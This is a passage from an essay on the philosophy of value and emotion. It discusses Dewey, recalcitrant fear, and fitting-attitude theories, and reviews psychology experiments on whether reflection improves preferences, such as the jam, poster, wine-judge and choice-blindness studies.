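Anderson, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, thinks that informed-desire theories come closest to Dewey's among the theories of the good now dominant. Dewey too connected the good with desires that people approve in calm and informed reflection. But the newer theories usually keep a person's character as it is and improve only what she knows and how well she thinks, whereas Dewey made character part of what people must appraise. Take a man who enjoys humiliating waiters. He already knows how they feel,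 and more information might only make him more skilful at it. Dewey would ask him the question from the 1932 *Ethics*, whether he could approve of a person with that desire. In Anderson's summary of Dewey's view, the good is what good people desire, meaning people with foresight and wide sympathies.

This gives Dewey the answer about the waiters that most people would want, but he has to use a value to get it. Railton was trying to define a person's good without presupposing any values, and "wide sympathies" is a phrase of praise. Dewey can reply that he wanted a method for improving judgements people already make, not a definition of the good that presupposes no values. People can also question their admiration for sympathy.

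Dewey also denied that there is such a thing as complete information. Circumstances keep changing and people keep imagining new ways of living, so there is no finished list of possible lives for a judge to survey. Dewey's account therefore does not need the fully informed judge whom Sobel and Rosati thought impossible.

Anderson adds that a fully informed person would have no desire to learn anything, and that such a life is hardly recognisable as human. As it stands, this objection doesn't apply to Railton, who explicitly asks what A+ would want for someone who still has things to learn. But Dewey had a further reason to distrust the ideal. He thought that learning and growing are themselves part of a good life, so wanting to skip to the end of inquiry to see what is really valuable is like wanting to skip living. Svavarsdóttir makes a similar suggestion on behalf of Lewis's theory, that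 the point of asking whether something is valuable may be to go through the thinking and feeling oneself. An oracle who supplied the answer would then be as unwelcome as someone who names the murderer when you are on the first page of a thriller. This is more persuasive about how to spend one's life than about what to drink when dehydrated, a question Lonnie would have been glad to have an oracle answer.

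For Dewey, what people desire and approve after reflection is evidence of what is good, and further inquiry can always overturn it. If it is only evidence, their approval doesn't make the thing good, which fits the weaker reading of his 1929 chapter. But Dewey, unlike Railton, can't say what fact it is evidence of. Suppose the listener hears her old song at a friend's wedding when she is forty, and loves it again. Railton would say that she and her circumstances determine whether the song is good for her, and that her new pleasure may or may not reflect that fact. Dewey would tell her to take the wedding into account along with the harmony classes, and to expect that hearing the song again at sixty may change her judgement.

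## Whether emotions contain judgements, 1963 to 2026

Brandt had to say that a fear of dogs is rational if it survives fifty vivid reminders that the neighbour's spaniel is harmless. Most people would call it irrational. A woman who backs away from the spaniel even though she knows it won't hurt her seems to have got something wrong, and since her beliefs are true, the mistake must be in her fear. But a fear can be wrong about a dog only if it is more than an unpleasant sensation like a toothache, which can't be wrong about anything. When philosophers returned to the emotions in the middle of the twentieth century, they therefore took up the question that had divided Dewey and Prall, whether thought is part of what we feel or only one of its causes.

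### Formal objects

In *Action, Emotion and Will* (1963), the English philosopher Anthony Kenny argued that emotions are more than feelings because each has a formal object. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Emotion* (2018) explains that a formal object is the property we implicitly ascribe to something by having an emotion about it. If a hiker is afraid of a bear, the bear is the particular object of her fear and danger is the formal object. People can be afraid of almost anything, but the formal object of fear is always danger. The formal object of anger is a slight, and that of sadness is a loss. If a man says he is afraid of a teaspoon, we can't understand his fear until he tells us why he thinks the teaspoon is dangerous.

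Formal objects explain why people can justify their emotions. A man can justify his anger by pointing to his brother's contemptuous tone, but he can't justify a pain in his back. Many philosophers went further and inferred that every emotion includes an evaluation. They argued that fear is appropriate only if there is danger, whereas a mere feeling is neither appropriate nor inappropriate, so fear must include a judgement or something like one.

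This conclusion doesn't follow. A smoke alarm goes off appropriately only if there is smoke, but it makes no judgements. The evaluation might also come before the fear. Müller (2021) counts Kenny himself among the philosophers who held that a person is aware of a thing's value first and then has the emotion. On that view, fear requires an awareness of danger but is distinct from it.

### A passenger who knows the figures

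Suppose Ruth works for an insurance company and knows that her flight is safer than the drive to the airport. She never worries when her children fly, and she doesn't buy extra insurance for her own flights. But as soon as the cabin door closes, her heart pounds, and she spends the flight listening to the engines. She says she knows it's silly.

*Philosophy and the Emotions* (Hatzimoysis, 2003) includes an essay on such cases by the American philosophers Justin D'Arms and Daniel Jacobson. They call an emotion recalcitrant if it persists although the person has made a judgement in tension with it. iCog's *The cognitive impenetrability of recalcitrant emotions* gives more everyday examples, such as anger at a colleague whose remark you know wasn't really offensive. Some people who say they are afraid of flying may actually be afraid of having a panic attack on board, which could be quite likely,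 but Ruth is afraid of the flight itself.

Robert Solomon had argued since 1973 that emotions are judgements, and Martha Nussbaum defends a similar view in *Emotions as Judgments of Value and Importance*. On this account, to be afraid is to accept that something threatens what one cares about. Reflection can show that a fear is false, and a person who accepts this should stop being afraid. Ruth is still afraid, on this account, because she holds two contradictory judgements about flying. Solomon makes this easier to believe by using "judgement" broadly. He includes the judgements by which we keep our balance, which we rarely notice and never put into words, and he thinks that dogs and babies make judgements too.

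D'Arms and Jacobson reply that if Ruth judged flying to be dangerous, even unconsciously, she would worry about her children, and she doesn't. The only evidence that she makes this judgement is her fear. If that is enough, then fear always includes a judgement of danger simply because of how we use the word "judgement", and we have learned nothing about fear. D'Arms and Jacobson make the same criticism of Patricia Greenspan and Robert Roberts, who hold that a frightened person need only think of the flight as dangerous, or "construe" it that way, without believing it. Another objection, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Bennett Helm among others, is that holding contradictory judgements is a different kind of irrationality from Ruth's. Someone who believes both that the bank is open and that it is closed is confused about the bank, but Ruth isn't confused about aeroplanes.

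Jesse Prinz, also writing in Hatzimoysis's collection, argues that emotions don't contain judgements at all. He develops the theory of William James, who held that fear is the feeling of one's pounding heart, quick breath and tense muscles. James asked readers to imagine an emotion and then subtract each bodily sensation in turn, and he predicted that nothing recognisable as the emotion would remain. The usual objection is that such sensations aren't about anything. Prinz replies by comparing emotions to a smoke alarm. The alarm has no concept of smoke, but its beep means smoke because its makers designed it to go off when there is smoke. Similarly, he thinks, evolution and learning have given us an inner response to bodily changes whose function is to occur when we are in danger. The response therefore represents danger without containing any thought of it.

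Prinz says thoughts are "causes, not components" of emotions, so he treats thought as external to fear, as Prall treated it as external to liking. The height, the noise and the closed door set off Ruth's fear whatever she believes about accident rates. Her fear is still inaccurate, like a smoke alarm that goes off when somebody burns the toast. She can't reason herself out of it, but reflection may gradually change what triggers it. Prinz imagines that each of us has a "calibration file" for an emotion, a store of thoughts and perceptions that set it off. A jealous man's file might include the smell of another man's cologne on his wife's shirt.

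Prinz's best evidence is a fast route in the brain from crude visual centres to the amygdala, which helps to control the body's response to threats. Because of this route, a coiled shape can make someone's heart race before the cortex has identified a snake. This is good evidence that fear can begin without a judgement. It is weaker evidence about Ruth's fear when she lies awake thinking about her flight the week before.

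Prinz also has to explain why Ruth is afraid of the flight rather than something else. Suppose she is also waiting for medical test results. Her pounding heart could belong to either fear. Prinz suggests that an emotion is about something if the person wouldn't have had the emotion without the thought of that thing. But if thinking about the flight made Ruth drink three cups of coffee, her heart might pound because of that thought without her being afraid of flying. He also suggests that the brain binds the emotion to the thought, much as it binds a voice to the moving face it seems to come from. That may be right, but then the thought of the flight seems to be part of her fear of flying. A similar problem arose for the view that the novice and the connoisseur could have the same liking for a Titian even though they see different things in it.

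### Illusions and stances

Christine Tappolet thinks fear is more like seeing. A pencil in a glass of water looks bent even to people who know it is straight. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she explains recalcitrant fear in the same way. A visitor who steps on to a transparent platform over the Grand Canyon may experience it as dangerous while judging it to be safe. On this account, fear contains an evaluation, because Ruth's fear presents the flight to her as dangerous. But the evaluation is not a judgement, and it requires no concept of danger, so a baby can make it too. Reflection can't change how the flight appears to Ruth, but it can stop her from trusting the appearance. Being afraid normally gives people some reason to believe they are in danger, just as seeing something blue gives them some reason to believe it is blue, but Ruth has better evidence that she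 is safe.

Helm objects that there is something irrational about Ruth's fear but not about seeing a pencil in water as bent. In his view, to fear something is to feel that it deserves attention and action, which Ruth denies when she judges that the flight is safe. The difference seems real, because Ruth can't stop listening to the engines, whereas nobody who sees the pencil as bent feels an urge to straighten it. Tappolet could reply that Ruth is unlucky, not irrational, and most of her fellow passengers would probably agree. But people can often reduce a fear with practice, while years of looking at pencils in water won't make them look straight, so it is reasonable to expect Ruth to do something about her fear.

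*In What Sense Are Emotions Evaluations?* (Teroni and Deonna 2014) argues that the judgement theory and the perceptual theory both wrongly locate the evaluation in what the emotion represents, when it lies in the kind of attitude the person takes. If one person believes that it will rain and another hopes that it will, they are thinking of the same thing, but only the believer takes it to be true, and she can do so without thinking about truth. Similarly, Ruth treats the flight as dangerous by fearing it, and her fear does not contain the thought that it is dangerous. *Emotions as Attitudes*, by Deonna and Teroni, explains these attitudes as felt bodily stances. To be afraid of something is roughly to feel one's whole body poised to get away from it.

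On this view the thought of danger is not part of fear, but fear gets its object from a perception or belief, which reflection can correct. If Ruth thinks that turbulence could snap the wing off her plane, an engineer can correct her. Her stance may remain afterwards, because a stance isn't an assertion, but it is incorrect, since the flight isn't dangerous. People can hold such a stance while sincerely asserting that they are safe, as when a visitor to an aquarium steps back from a shark that she knows is behind glass.

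*What kind of evaluative states are emotions?* (2019) defends the perceptual theory by attacking Deonna and Teroni's. Its main objection is that their central argument fails to show that emotions do not represent properties such as danger. The comparison with belief certainly can't show this alone. People may believe things without thinking about truth, but Ruth would say that the flight *feels* dangerous to her. If nothing presents the flight to her as dangerous, we also need to explain why her body is poised for escape.

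Ruth's case is a serious problem for any non-trivial form of the judgement theory. The other accounts can all explain why her fear persists without making her verdict that flying is safe or dangerous part of the fear. But other thoughts may still be part of it. Suppose an attendant tells Ruth she has boarded a flight simulator by mistake. Her heart may go on pounding for a minute, but she can no longer be afraid that *this flight* will crash, because she knows there is no flight. So a fear can include a belief about what is happening without including a judgement about how bad it is. Perry's argument about the first judgement left open the same possibility for liking.

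### How far reflection can reshape an emotion

D'Arms and Jacobson explain why reflection ends some emotions and not others. They think fear, anger, disgust, shame, pride and several more are natural emotions, each produced by a distinct mechanism that evolved to deal with a recurring problem in human life. We can pick out narrower emotions by adding a thought to a natural one. Their example is "tenure rage", the anger of an academic whose university has refused her a permanent post. If she learns that the rejection letter was a mistake and she has the post, she may remain in a bad temper, but she can't still have tenure rage.

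The academic may also feel resentment, if resentment is anger that includes the thought that somebody has wronged her. Suppose she concludes a year later that the committee's decision was fair. D'Arms and Jacobson think she may well still feel angry when she passes its members in the corridor, but that it would be hard to describe her as still resenting them, because resentment, unlike her anger, includes the thought that she was wronged. They conclude that stable recalcitrance is common among natural emotions because a separate mechanism produces these emotions, and can keep producing them when they conflict with what the person thinks. It also matters what the mechanism evolved to detect. The most commonly diagnosed phobias concern things like snakes, insects and heights, which threatened our ancestors. A man can know that garter snakes are harmless and still be afraid of them all his life.

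This limits the refinement claim without refuting it. D'Arms and Jacobson agree that people have some rational control over their emotions, but think some reasons work better than others. When a father and his small son walk past a growling dog, it would be useful for the father not to be afraid, because dogs are said to smell fear and he wants to set a good example. Thinking about this is unlikely to calm him. Noticing that the dog is a pug and can't do him much harm is much more likely to help. That consideration bears on whether the dog is fearsome, and D'Arms and Jacobson call it a consideration of fittingness.

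D'Arms and Jacobson therefore keep Kenny's formal objects, but as standards for criticising emotions rather than conditions for having them. Philippa Foot had claimed that nobody can be proud of a thing without believing it to be in some way splendid and in some way his own. But football fans are proud when their team wins, although they know they didn't score. D'Arms and Jacobson suggest that the victory is the fan's own only in the sense that he can be proud of it. Foot's formula is still useful as a standard for criticising pride. A philosopher who thinks the fan has nothing to be proud of accepts that he is proud but thinks his pride doesn't fit.

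### Value as what merits a response

Some philosophers hold a fitting-attitude theory of value, which defines a thing as good if it is fitting to value it. Brentano had similarly called a thing good if it is correct to love it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitting Attitude Theories of Value* starts from examples that sound like platitudes, such as that a person is admirable if it is fitting to admire her. The definition doesn't mention what anybody does or would admire, so a swindler isn't admirable just because crowds admire him, or because a fully informed person would. This is an advantage over theories such as Lewis's. Fitting-attitude theories also avoid White's objection to Dewey, because their definition of value includes an "ought" of some kind.

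They therefore don't support the claim that judgement constitutes value, at least not in any simple form. Value is essentially connected with attitudes, but something can have value even if nobody has the relevant attitude or judges it fitting. For example, a brave act that no one saw was still worthy of admiration.

It is difficult to say what makes an attitude fitting. A natural answer is that there is good enough reason to have it, but this leads to the "wrong kind of reason" problem. *The Relevance of the Wrong Kind of Reasons* credits Wlodek Rabinowicz and Toni Rønnow-Rasmussen's paper "The Strike of the Demon" (2004) with giving the debate its present form.

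1. Suppose that someone is admirable if there is good enough reason to admire him.
2. An evil demon announces that he will torture thousands of people unless you admire him.
3. Preventing torture on that scale is an excellent reason to do almost anything, including admiring a demon.
4. By step 1, the demon is admirable.
5. But he is not admirable, and his threat makes him even less so.

PhilPapers' *Buck passing accounts of moral value* describes a version in which the demon threatens to wipe out humanity unless you admire a saucer of mud. The problem also arises without a demon. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that desiring happiness may make people less likely to achieve it. That would be a reason not to desire happiness, but it wouldn't show that happiness is undesirable.

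One reply is to reject step 3. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Three Strategies for Solving the Wrong Kind of Reasons Problem* describes philosophers who say that the threat is only a reason to try or intend to admire the demon, not a reason to admire him. They say the same about Pascal's wager, which offers a reason to get oneself to believe in God but no evidence that God exists. Their view is supported by the fact that you can't come to admire the demon by thinking about how many people he will torture. You would have to find a hypnotist, or look for some good quality in the demon, such as his patience. If you found one, that quality would be your reason for admiring him. Still, it sounds odd to say that someone has no reason to admire the demon when thousands of people will suffer if she doesn't.

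In *Fittingness First*, McHugh and Way reject step 1 instead. They take fittingness as basic and explain reasons in terms of it, so no number of good reasons to admire the demon can make admiration fitting. This avoids the problem, but they can't explain fittingness by anything simpler. Moore might have said that they had found another unanalysable property. They could answer that people already understand this one, since everybody can distinguish saying that a joke isn't funny from saying that it would be tactless to laugh.

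This distinction gives the refinement claim a condition that Stevenson's theory couldn't supply. Reflection makes an attitude more reliable when it brings the attitude into line with reasons of the right kind. Brandt's man who turned against socialised medicine to stay in his club had the wrong kind of reason, because staying in the club had nothing to do with whether socialised medicine is good. He may have thought very hard about his club and ended up with a less reliable attitude than before.

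### Neither value nor feeling first

If the admirable is what merits admiration, we may want to know what admiration is. Foot had raised this difficulty for everyone who explains value by feelings, from Hume onwards. We can't explain wrongdoing as what merits guilt if guilt is the feeling of having done wrong. D'Arms and Jacobson add that defining the feeling's object independently can be just as awkward. If danger is simply the probability of injury, we can look it up in Ruth's accident tables and don't need to mention fear.

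David Wiggins, in "A Sensible Subjectivism?" (1987), accepts the circle because he isn't trying to define value for people who have no idea of it. All we can say about what makes very different jokes funny is that they merit amusement, and we can distinguish amusement from other kinds of pleasure only as a response to what is funny, so neither comes first. People start with some jokes and some laughter, and then they begin to criticise. They tell a boy that his joke is cruel rather than funny, and he may find that he no longer laughs at jokes like that. Over the generations, such criticism changes what amuses people and refines their sense of what is funny.

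John McDowell defended a similar position in the 1980s, partly by comparing values with colours. We can't explain what redness is without mentioning how red things look to people, but a tomato in a closed fridge is still red. He argued that values likewise depend on human sensibility but not on anybody's current feelings. He also noted that the comparison fails in one respect, because a red thing merely causes us to see it as red, whereas a dangerous thing *merits* fear. We can therefore ask whether a fear makes sense, but there is no similar question about seeing red.

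Wiggins and McDowell reject both answers to the Euthyphro question. People's laughter doesn't make the joke funny, but we also can't first identify its funniness without using a sense of humour and then find that people laugh at it. This is an attractive account of humour, and of the listener's pop song. She now finds the key change corny, and it is hard to say what corniness is without mentioning the wince it deserves. But the account doesn't help much when sensibilities diverge. Her classmates wince, her old friends don't, and each group can claim the finer sense of what merits a wince. Brentano had the same problem with people who each experience their own love as correct.

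D'Arms and Jacobson share the starting point but give natural emotions priority. They think fear partly fixes what "fearsome" means, so criticism could change the emotion and the concept only so far. They also deny that accident tables settle what is fearsome. Suppose someone is considering a hobby that many people find addictive. He could learn from statistics how likely he is to get hooked, but he would still have to ask whether getting hooked is something to fear. By the same reasoning, Ruth can learn from her figures how unlikely a crash is, but not how much fear a very small chance of falling for several minutes deserves. She thinks it deserves none. If she changed her mind, her fear would no longer be recalcitrant, even though she would still believe the same figures.

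### Valuing as a complex

An episode of fear may last a few minutes, but a woman who values her garden does so for years, even while she is asleep. Some philosophers have therefore argued that valuing is not a single emotion. In *Value in Ethics and Economics* (1993), Elizabeth Anderson describes it as a complex of attitudes that shows in what people notice, feel, want, think about and do. She thinks there are many ways to value things, such as loving our children, respecting strangers, admiring pianists and using saucepans. A person who treated her children as she treats her saucepans would value them in the wrong way, however highly she rated them. Anderson accepts a kind of fitting-attitude theory, on which a thing is good if it is rational to value it in one of these ways.

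In "Valuing", an essay in *Equality and Tradition* (2010), Samuel Scheffler divides valuing into four parts. The woman values her garden if she believes that it is good or worthwhile, is liable to various emotions about it, such as pleasure when the roses come out and distress when somebody tramples them, is disposed to experience those emotions as merited, and is disposed to treat facts about the garden as reasons to act. This explains how people can think a thing valuable without valuing it. She may believe that stamp collecting is worthwhile without caring what happens to anyone's stamps. Scheffler's account also resembles Dewey's description of desire as a "union of prizing and appraising".

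For Scheffler, then, valuing something includes two judgements, the belief that it is good and the sense that the emotions are merited. A feeling can exist without either. Rossi and colleagues reject this kind of account and say that to value something is to have a sentiment, a type of affective state, towards it. There are several types of sentiment, and each is a different way of valuing. Their account fits someone who has lost his faith and thinks his old rosary is a worthless string of beads, but would still run back into a burning house for it. Scheffler would have to say that he is attached to the rosary without valuing it. The disagreement may be only about the word "valuing", as it was when Dewey and Prall disagreed about the cat and the cream.

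The difference matters more when the judgement is wrong. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn helps Jim escape from slavery, although he has been taught that this is stealing. He thinks it over, concludes that he ought to turn Jim in, and writes a letter to Jim's owner. Then he remembers Jim's kindness to him and tears up the letter, convinced that he is being wicked. Huck's sympathy is as recalcitrant as Ruth's fear, and he doesn't experience it as merited, so by Scheffler's standard he doesn't fully value Jim's freedom. But his sympathy fits its object and his judgement is false, so bringing his feelings into line with his judgement would have made them less reliable.

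## Experiments on reflection and preference, 1991 to 2026

No experiment directly measures whether thinking makes people's attitudes more reliable. Readers of *Huckleberry Finn* can tell that Huck's sympathy was sounder than his judgement because they know that slavery was wrong, but psychologists studying attitudes to jam or wine have no standard that definite to check those attitudes against. Researchers instead measure things that might go with reliability, such as agreement with experts, satisfaction a few weeks later, or giving the same verdict twice.

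The experiments also use "reflection" for activities that have little in common. A man choosing between two flats, for example, can ask himself why he prefers one of them (introspection), ask the neighbours about damp (gathering information), or talk it over with his sister. If he moves often, he can also notice which flats he was sorry to leave and choose better next time (practice with feedback).

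Dewey's claim is mainly about asking the neighbours and learning from earlier flats, the two activities that show what an enjoyment depends on and leads to. On his view, talking to the sister helps if she points out something the man has overlooked. The best-known experiments on reflection are about people merely asking themselves why they like what they like, and Dewey did not suggest that this could improve their taste.

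### Reasons for liking jam

Wilson and Schooler (1991), in *Thinking too much*, compared 49 college students' preferences among strawberry jams with experts' ratings. According to The MIT Press Reader's *What the Science Actually Says About Unconscious Decision Making*, each student tasted five jams picked to cover a wide range of quality. Half of the students then wrote down why they liked or disliked each jam, while the others, the control group, wrote about why they had chosen their main subject at university. When the students rated the jams, the correlation between their rankings and the experts' was 0.55 in the control group and 0.11 in the group that had given reasons (1 would mean perfect agreement and 0 no relationship).

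With only five jams, a single swap can change this figure a lot. A student who ranks the jams as the experts do, but swaps the best and fourth best, has a rank correlation of 0.1.

In the second study, 243 students chose among college courses. Some analysed their reasons, and others evaluated every attribute of every course. Both groups' choices agreed less with expert opinion than the control group's did. Wilson and Schooler think that analysing reasons draws people's attention to poor criteria, while evaluating many attributes makes the options seem more alike.

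The MIT Press Reader gives reasons for caution about the jam experiment. Most of the students tasted all five jams before explaining their opinion of any, so they may have relied on muddled memories. Five students in an early version gave their reasons straight after each tasting and agreed with the experts more closely, though five people are too few to establish much. The students may also have tried to make their ratings match what they had just written, in case the experimenters were checking for consistency. Teachers still use the procedure as a demonstration, and Mende-Siedlecki and Van Bavel made a video of it, but these demonstrations are not replications.

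Even if the result is sound, it is unclear what the students who gave reasons got wrong. Someone who prefers the jam that experts rank last, and enjoys it every morning, doesn't seem to be making a mistake. Hume would disagree, since he took the joint verdict of good critics as the standard of taste, but the experiment can't show that this standard is right.

### Posters to take home

Wilson's group accepted this point and instead judged choices by whether people stayed happy with them. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction* (1993), Wilson, Lisle and colleagues showed five posters to 43 women at the University of Virginia. Two were of paintings, Monet's water lilies and Van Gogh's irises. The other three were meant to be funny, including one of a cat on a rope above the words "Gimme a Break". Half of the women wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster,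 while the control group wrote about their studies and career plans. Everyone then rated the posters. As a surprise, the experimenter told each woman she could keep one, and left her alone with bins of rolled-up copies so that nobody would see which she took.

Of the 21 women in the control group, 20 took the Monet or the Van Gogh, compared with 14 of the 22 who had given reasons. About three weeks later, a caller reached 40 of the women and asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and planned to keep it, how much they liked it, and how much money they would want for it. The women who had given reasons were less satisfied. The paper's figures imply a difference of about 0.7 of a standard deviation, which is large, but with so few women the true difference could easily be anything from 0.1 to 1.4.

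Wilson and colleagues think this happened because it is easier to say something nice about a poster of a cat on a rope than about one of water lilies. On average, the women wrote about two reasons for liking each funny poster and one for disliking it, and their ratings closely followed these reasons. At home they stopped rehearsing the reasons and saw posters as they normally did.

If giving reasons reduced satisfaction only by changing which poster women took, those who gave reasons and still took a painting should have been as happy with it as women in the control group who took one. On a scale where the average is 0, they scored −0.10, whereas the control women scored 0.23. The six who gave reasons and took a funny poster scored lowest, at −0.45. These groups are too small to settle anything, and they were formed by the women's own choices of poster. But giving reasons may also have reduced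 satisfaction in some other way.

The paper says that a change of attitude is not in itself harmful, since the new attitude might be better informed. It is not in itself an improvement either. When a rating rises from 4 to 6, something has influenced it, but people's ratings also rise in sunny weather. To call the change an improvement, we need a standard and a reason to accept it. Later satisfaction is a reasonable standard for posters, but a worse one for attitudes that affect other people, since the callous man was also satisfied.

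The poster study fits Dewey's view rather well, though some readers take it as evidence against him. The women learned nothing new about the posters from giving reasons, but they did learn from living with one. A woman who was tired of the cat by the end of term had predicted wrongly before she lived with it, and had then learned from experience what she likes to have on her wall.

The harm may also depend on how much a person knows. Among women who had taken fewer art courses, satisfaction was 0.21 in the control group and −0.54 in the group that gave reasons. Among those who had taken more, it was 0.14 and −0.02. The difference between these gaps could be due to chance, but a real difference would make sense, because someone who has studied painting can probably explain why she likes the Monet.

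Wilson and colleagues mention two other findings that narrow their conclusion. People who concentrate on a feeling without trying to explain it do not change their attitudes in the same way, and people who analysed their reasons on four separate occasions changed their attitudes about as much as people who did so once. Brandt expected repetition to make a difference, but he meant repeatedly going over facts, whereas these people went over their own explanations.

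### Choosing without deliberating

The Dutch psychologist Ap Dijksterhuis made the much bolder claim that people facing a complicated choice do better if they don't consciously deliberate at all. He thought that while someone does a puzzle, unconscious thought can weigh more information than conscious thought can. The MIT Press Reader reports that in an early study published in *Science*, 60% of the people who had been busy with a distracting task chose the best of four cars, compared with 25% of those who had deliberated. People picking at random would also be right 25% of the time.

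That comparison had 20 people in each group, and groups this small often differ by luck. If half of all people would pick the best car whatever they did beforehand, two groups of 20 would differ by more than 30 percentage points about one time in 25. If many laboratories try such an experiment, and journals prefer to publish surprising results, some large differences will be published even if there is no effect.

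In *New findings on unconscious versus conscious thought in decision making*, Acker ran a version of the study with 98 Australian students and found no clear advantage for unconscious thought. He also pooled 17 experiments and found little evidence for one. Supporters of the theory replied in 2011 with a larger analysis, arguing that the advantage was real but appeared only under certain conditions. For example, a word-search puzzle was supposed to work better as a distraction than anagrams. In *The unconscious thought advantage*, Nieuwenstein and van Rijn (2012) ran four experiments that met these conditions and found no significant advantage in any of them.

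Three years later, Nieuwenstein, Wierenga and colleagues (2015) ran the largest test, reported in *On making the right choice*. Each of 399 psychology students in Amsterdam made one choice after deliberating and another after a distraction.

1. A student saw 48 displays, each lasting 2.5 seconds, which described four cars or four apartments by twelve features each.
2. The best option had nine desirable features, two others had six, and the worst had three.
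3. Before one of the choices, the student did a word-search puzzle for three minutes. Before the other, she thought about the options, either for three minutes or for as long as she liked.
4. She then said which option was best.

Students chose the best option 61.9% of the time after the puzzle and 58.2% of the time after deliberating, a difference that chance could easily produce (p = 0.30). On each student's first choice alone, the figures were 55.2% and 55.6%. Nieuwenstein and colleagues calculated that these first choices were about eight times as likely if there was no effect as if there was an effect of the size that Dijksterhuis's group had been reporting.

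They then combined 61 results, including their own. Of these, 45 showed no significant difference, 12 favoured distraction and 4 favoured deliberation. The average advantage for distraction was 0.15 standard deviations, but the significant results favouring it came from small, imprecise studies. When the researchers corrected for small studies that had probably gone unpublished because they found the opposite, the average fell almost to zero, at 0.018.

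This removes the case for leaving decisions to the unconscious, but it doesn't show that deliberation helps. Students who could deliberate for as long as they liked took an average of 23 seconds, and Nieuwenstein and colleagues suspect that most people made up their minds while the features were appearing. Participants also couldn't look anything up, see the list again or take the car for a drive, as a real buyer can.

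The standard for a good choice is also debatable. The experimenters counted desirable features, so in some of these studies plenty of cupholders was worth as much as low fuel use. The MIT Press Reader describes later studies in which people said how much each feature mattered to them. Most chose the car that best fitted those weights, whether they had deliberated, done a puzzle or chosen immediately. Dewey would add that a buyer may change the weights as he deliberates, like the man choosing a suit. Experimenters who fix the weights in advance can only count such a change as an error, if they detect it at all.

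### The same wine three times

If agreement with experts is to be a standard, each expert should at least judge consistently. Robert Hodgson, a small winery owner, tested this at the California State Fair wine competition between 2005 and 2008, with about 65 judges each year. He arranged for each panel to receive three glasses from the same bottle, scattered among the other wines, and described the experiment in *An Examination of Judge Reliability at a Major U.S. Wine Competition* (2008).

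Only about one judge in ten gave all three glasses of the same wine scores that would have earned the same medal, or no medal. Another one in ten sometimes gave the same wine scores ranging from bronze to gold. Judges were more consistent about wines they disliked. In a later study of thirteen American competitions, Hodgson looked at 2,440 wines entered in more than three of them. Of these, 47% won a gold medal somewhere, but 84% of those won nothing in at least one other competition.

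The judges worked in difficult conditions, since a palate tires after dozens of wines, and they might do better over dinner. Consistency is also a minimal standard, because a judge who gave every wine 90 points would be perfectly consistent and useless. But if a judge gives the same wine a bronze at ten o'clock and a gold at eleven, at least one of the scores is wrong, because the wine cannot deserve both.

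Wine judges have a lot of practice, but mostly without feedback. A judge who gives a gold medal to a wine she rejected an hour earlier will not normally find out. The nurse with an eye for sick children did find out when she was wrong. Hodgson's results therefore count against the idea that practice alone makes taste reliable. They are less informative about practice with feedback, which Dewey recommended. An experimenter could test that by telling half of the judges each evening which glasses had come from the same bottle, and seeing whether they became more consistent than the others.

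### Seeing a painting again

Hume expected critics to become better judges of a work after returning to it. But people tend to like things more just because they have encountered them before, which psychologists call the mere exposure effect. In *Gustave Caillebotte, French Impressionism, and Mere Exposure* (2003), the psychologist James Cutting asked how much of the admiration for famous paintings comes from this effect.

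Cutting paired similar Impressionist paintings and counted how often each had appeared in books in the library at Cornell University. Students there tended to prefer the painting from each pair that had appeared more often, although they seldom recognised either. This might only mean that publishers reproduce better paintings more often. So during a lecture course on perception, he showed students the paintings for a couple of seconds at a time, without comment, and showed those that were rarer in the books several times as often. By the end of the course, the students no longer preferred the paintings that had appeared more often in the books.

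If a few glimpses can do this, familiarity probably explains part of a work's lasting reputation. Caillebotte, a painter and collector, helped shape the Impressionist canon by leaving his friends' pictures to the French state, and museums and books have shown them ever since. This is a problem for anyone who uses the test of time to identify good art, since people may still admire a work partly because earlier admirers kept showing it to them.

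Aaron Meskin and three colleagues pointed out that Cutting had used only good paintings. If exposure works by familiarity alone, it should increase liking for bad paintings as well. For *Mere Exposure to Bad Art* (2013), they showed students on a lecture course landscapes by the Victorian painter John Everett Millais and by Thomas Kinkade, an American painter whose work critics generally despise. The more often the students had seen a Kinkade, the less they liked it, but their liking for the Millais paintings showed no clear decline.

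So repeated viewing must provide more than familiarity. Perhaps the students gradually noticed how crude the Kinkades were, as Hume would have predicted. But the study compared only one painter on each side, and Kinkade's pictures differ from Millais's in more than quality. They are brighter, sweeter and more like one another, and people may tire of sweet pictures without learning that they are bad. The experiment shows that liking changes differently for the two painters, but we have to rely on the critics' opinion of Kinkade to call the change an improvement.

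### The order of the questions

One way to assess people's judgement without knowing the right answer is to check whether irrelevant things influence it. Suppose 60% of one group approve of a policy when it is described one way, and 40% of a similar group approve when the same policy is described in different words. Then at least 20% of people would change their answer with the wording. Those people would be wrong under one of the two descriptions, whether or not the policy is good.

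Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman used this standard to test professional philosophers, who reflect on such questions for a living. In *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015), they used a problem about a disease that threatens 600 people. One programme will save 200 for certain. The other has a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. People tend to prefer the certain option when they read that 200 "will be saved", and the gamble when they read that 400 "will die", although both describe the same outcome. The philosophers also judged several trolley cases, in which someone can save five people from a runaway vehicle by causing one person's death, and read the cases in different orders.

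The wording and the order affected the philosophers at least as much as they affected academics in other fields. Philosophers who said they already had a stable opinion on the issue, or that they specialised in it, did no better. Schwitzgebel and Cushman made some participants wait before answering and encouraged them to think about other ways of describing the case, but this did not help either.

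This is discouraging for anyone who expects argument and discussion to make moral judgements more reliable, at least about cases like these. Dewey's defenders can correctly reply that philosophers never learn the outcome of their decisions about trolleys, so they have had even less feedback than wine judges. But if they respond to every discouraging result by saying that people were doing the wrong kind of reflecting, no experiment could ever count against the refinement claim.

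### Defending a choice you didn't make

Some influences are even less relevant than the order of two questions. In an experiment that Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published in 2005, people looked at photographs of two faces and pointed to the more attractive one. The experimenter then used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had chosen it. Most of the time they didn't notice the switch. One man said he liked the woman's earrings, although the woman he had chosen wasn't wearing any. Johansson et al. (2006) call this choice blindness in *How Something Can Be Said About Telling More Than We Can Know*.

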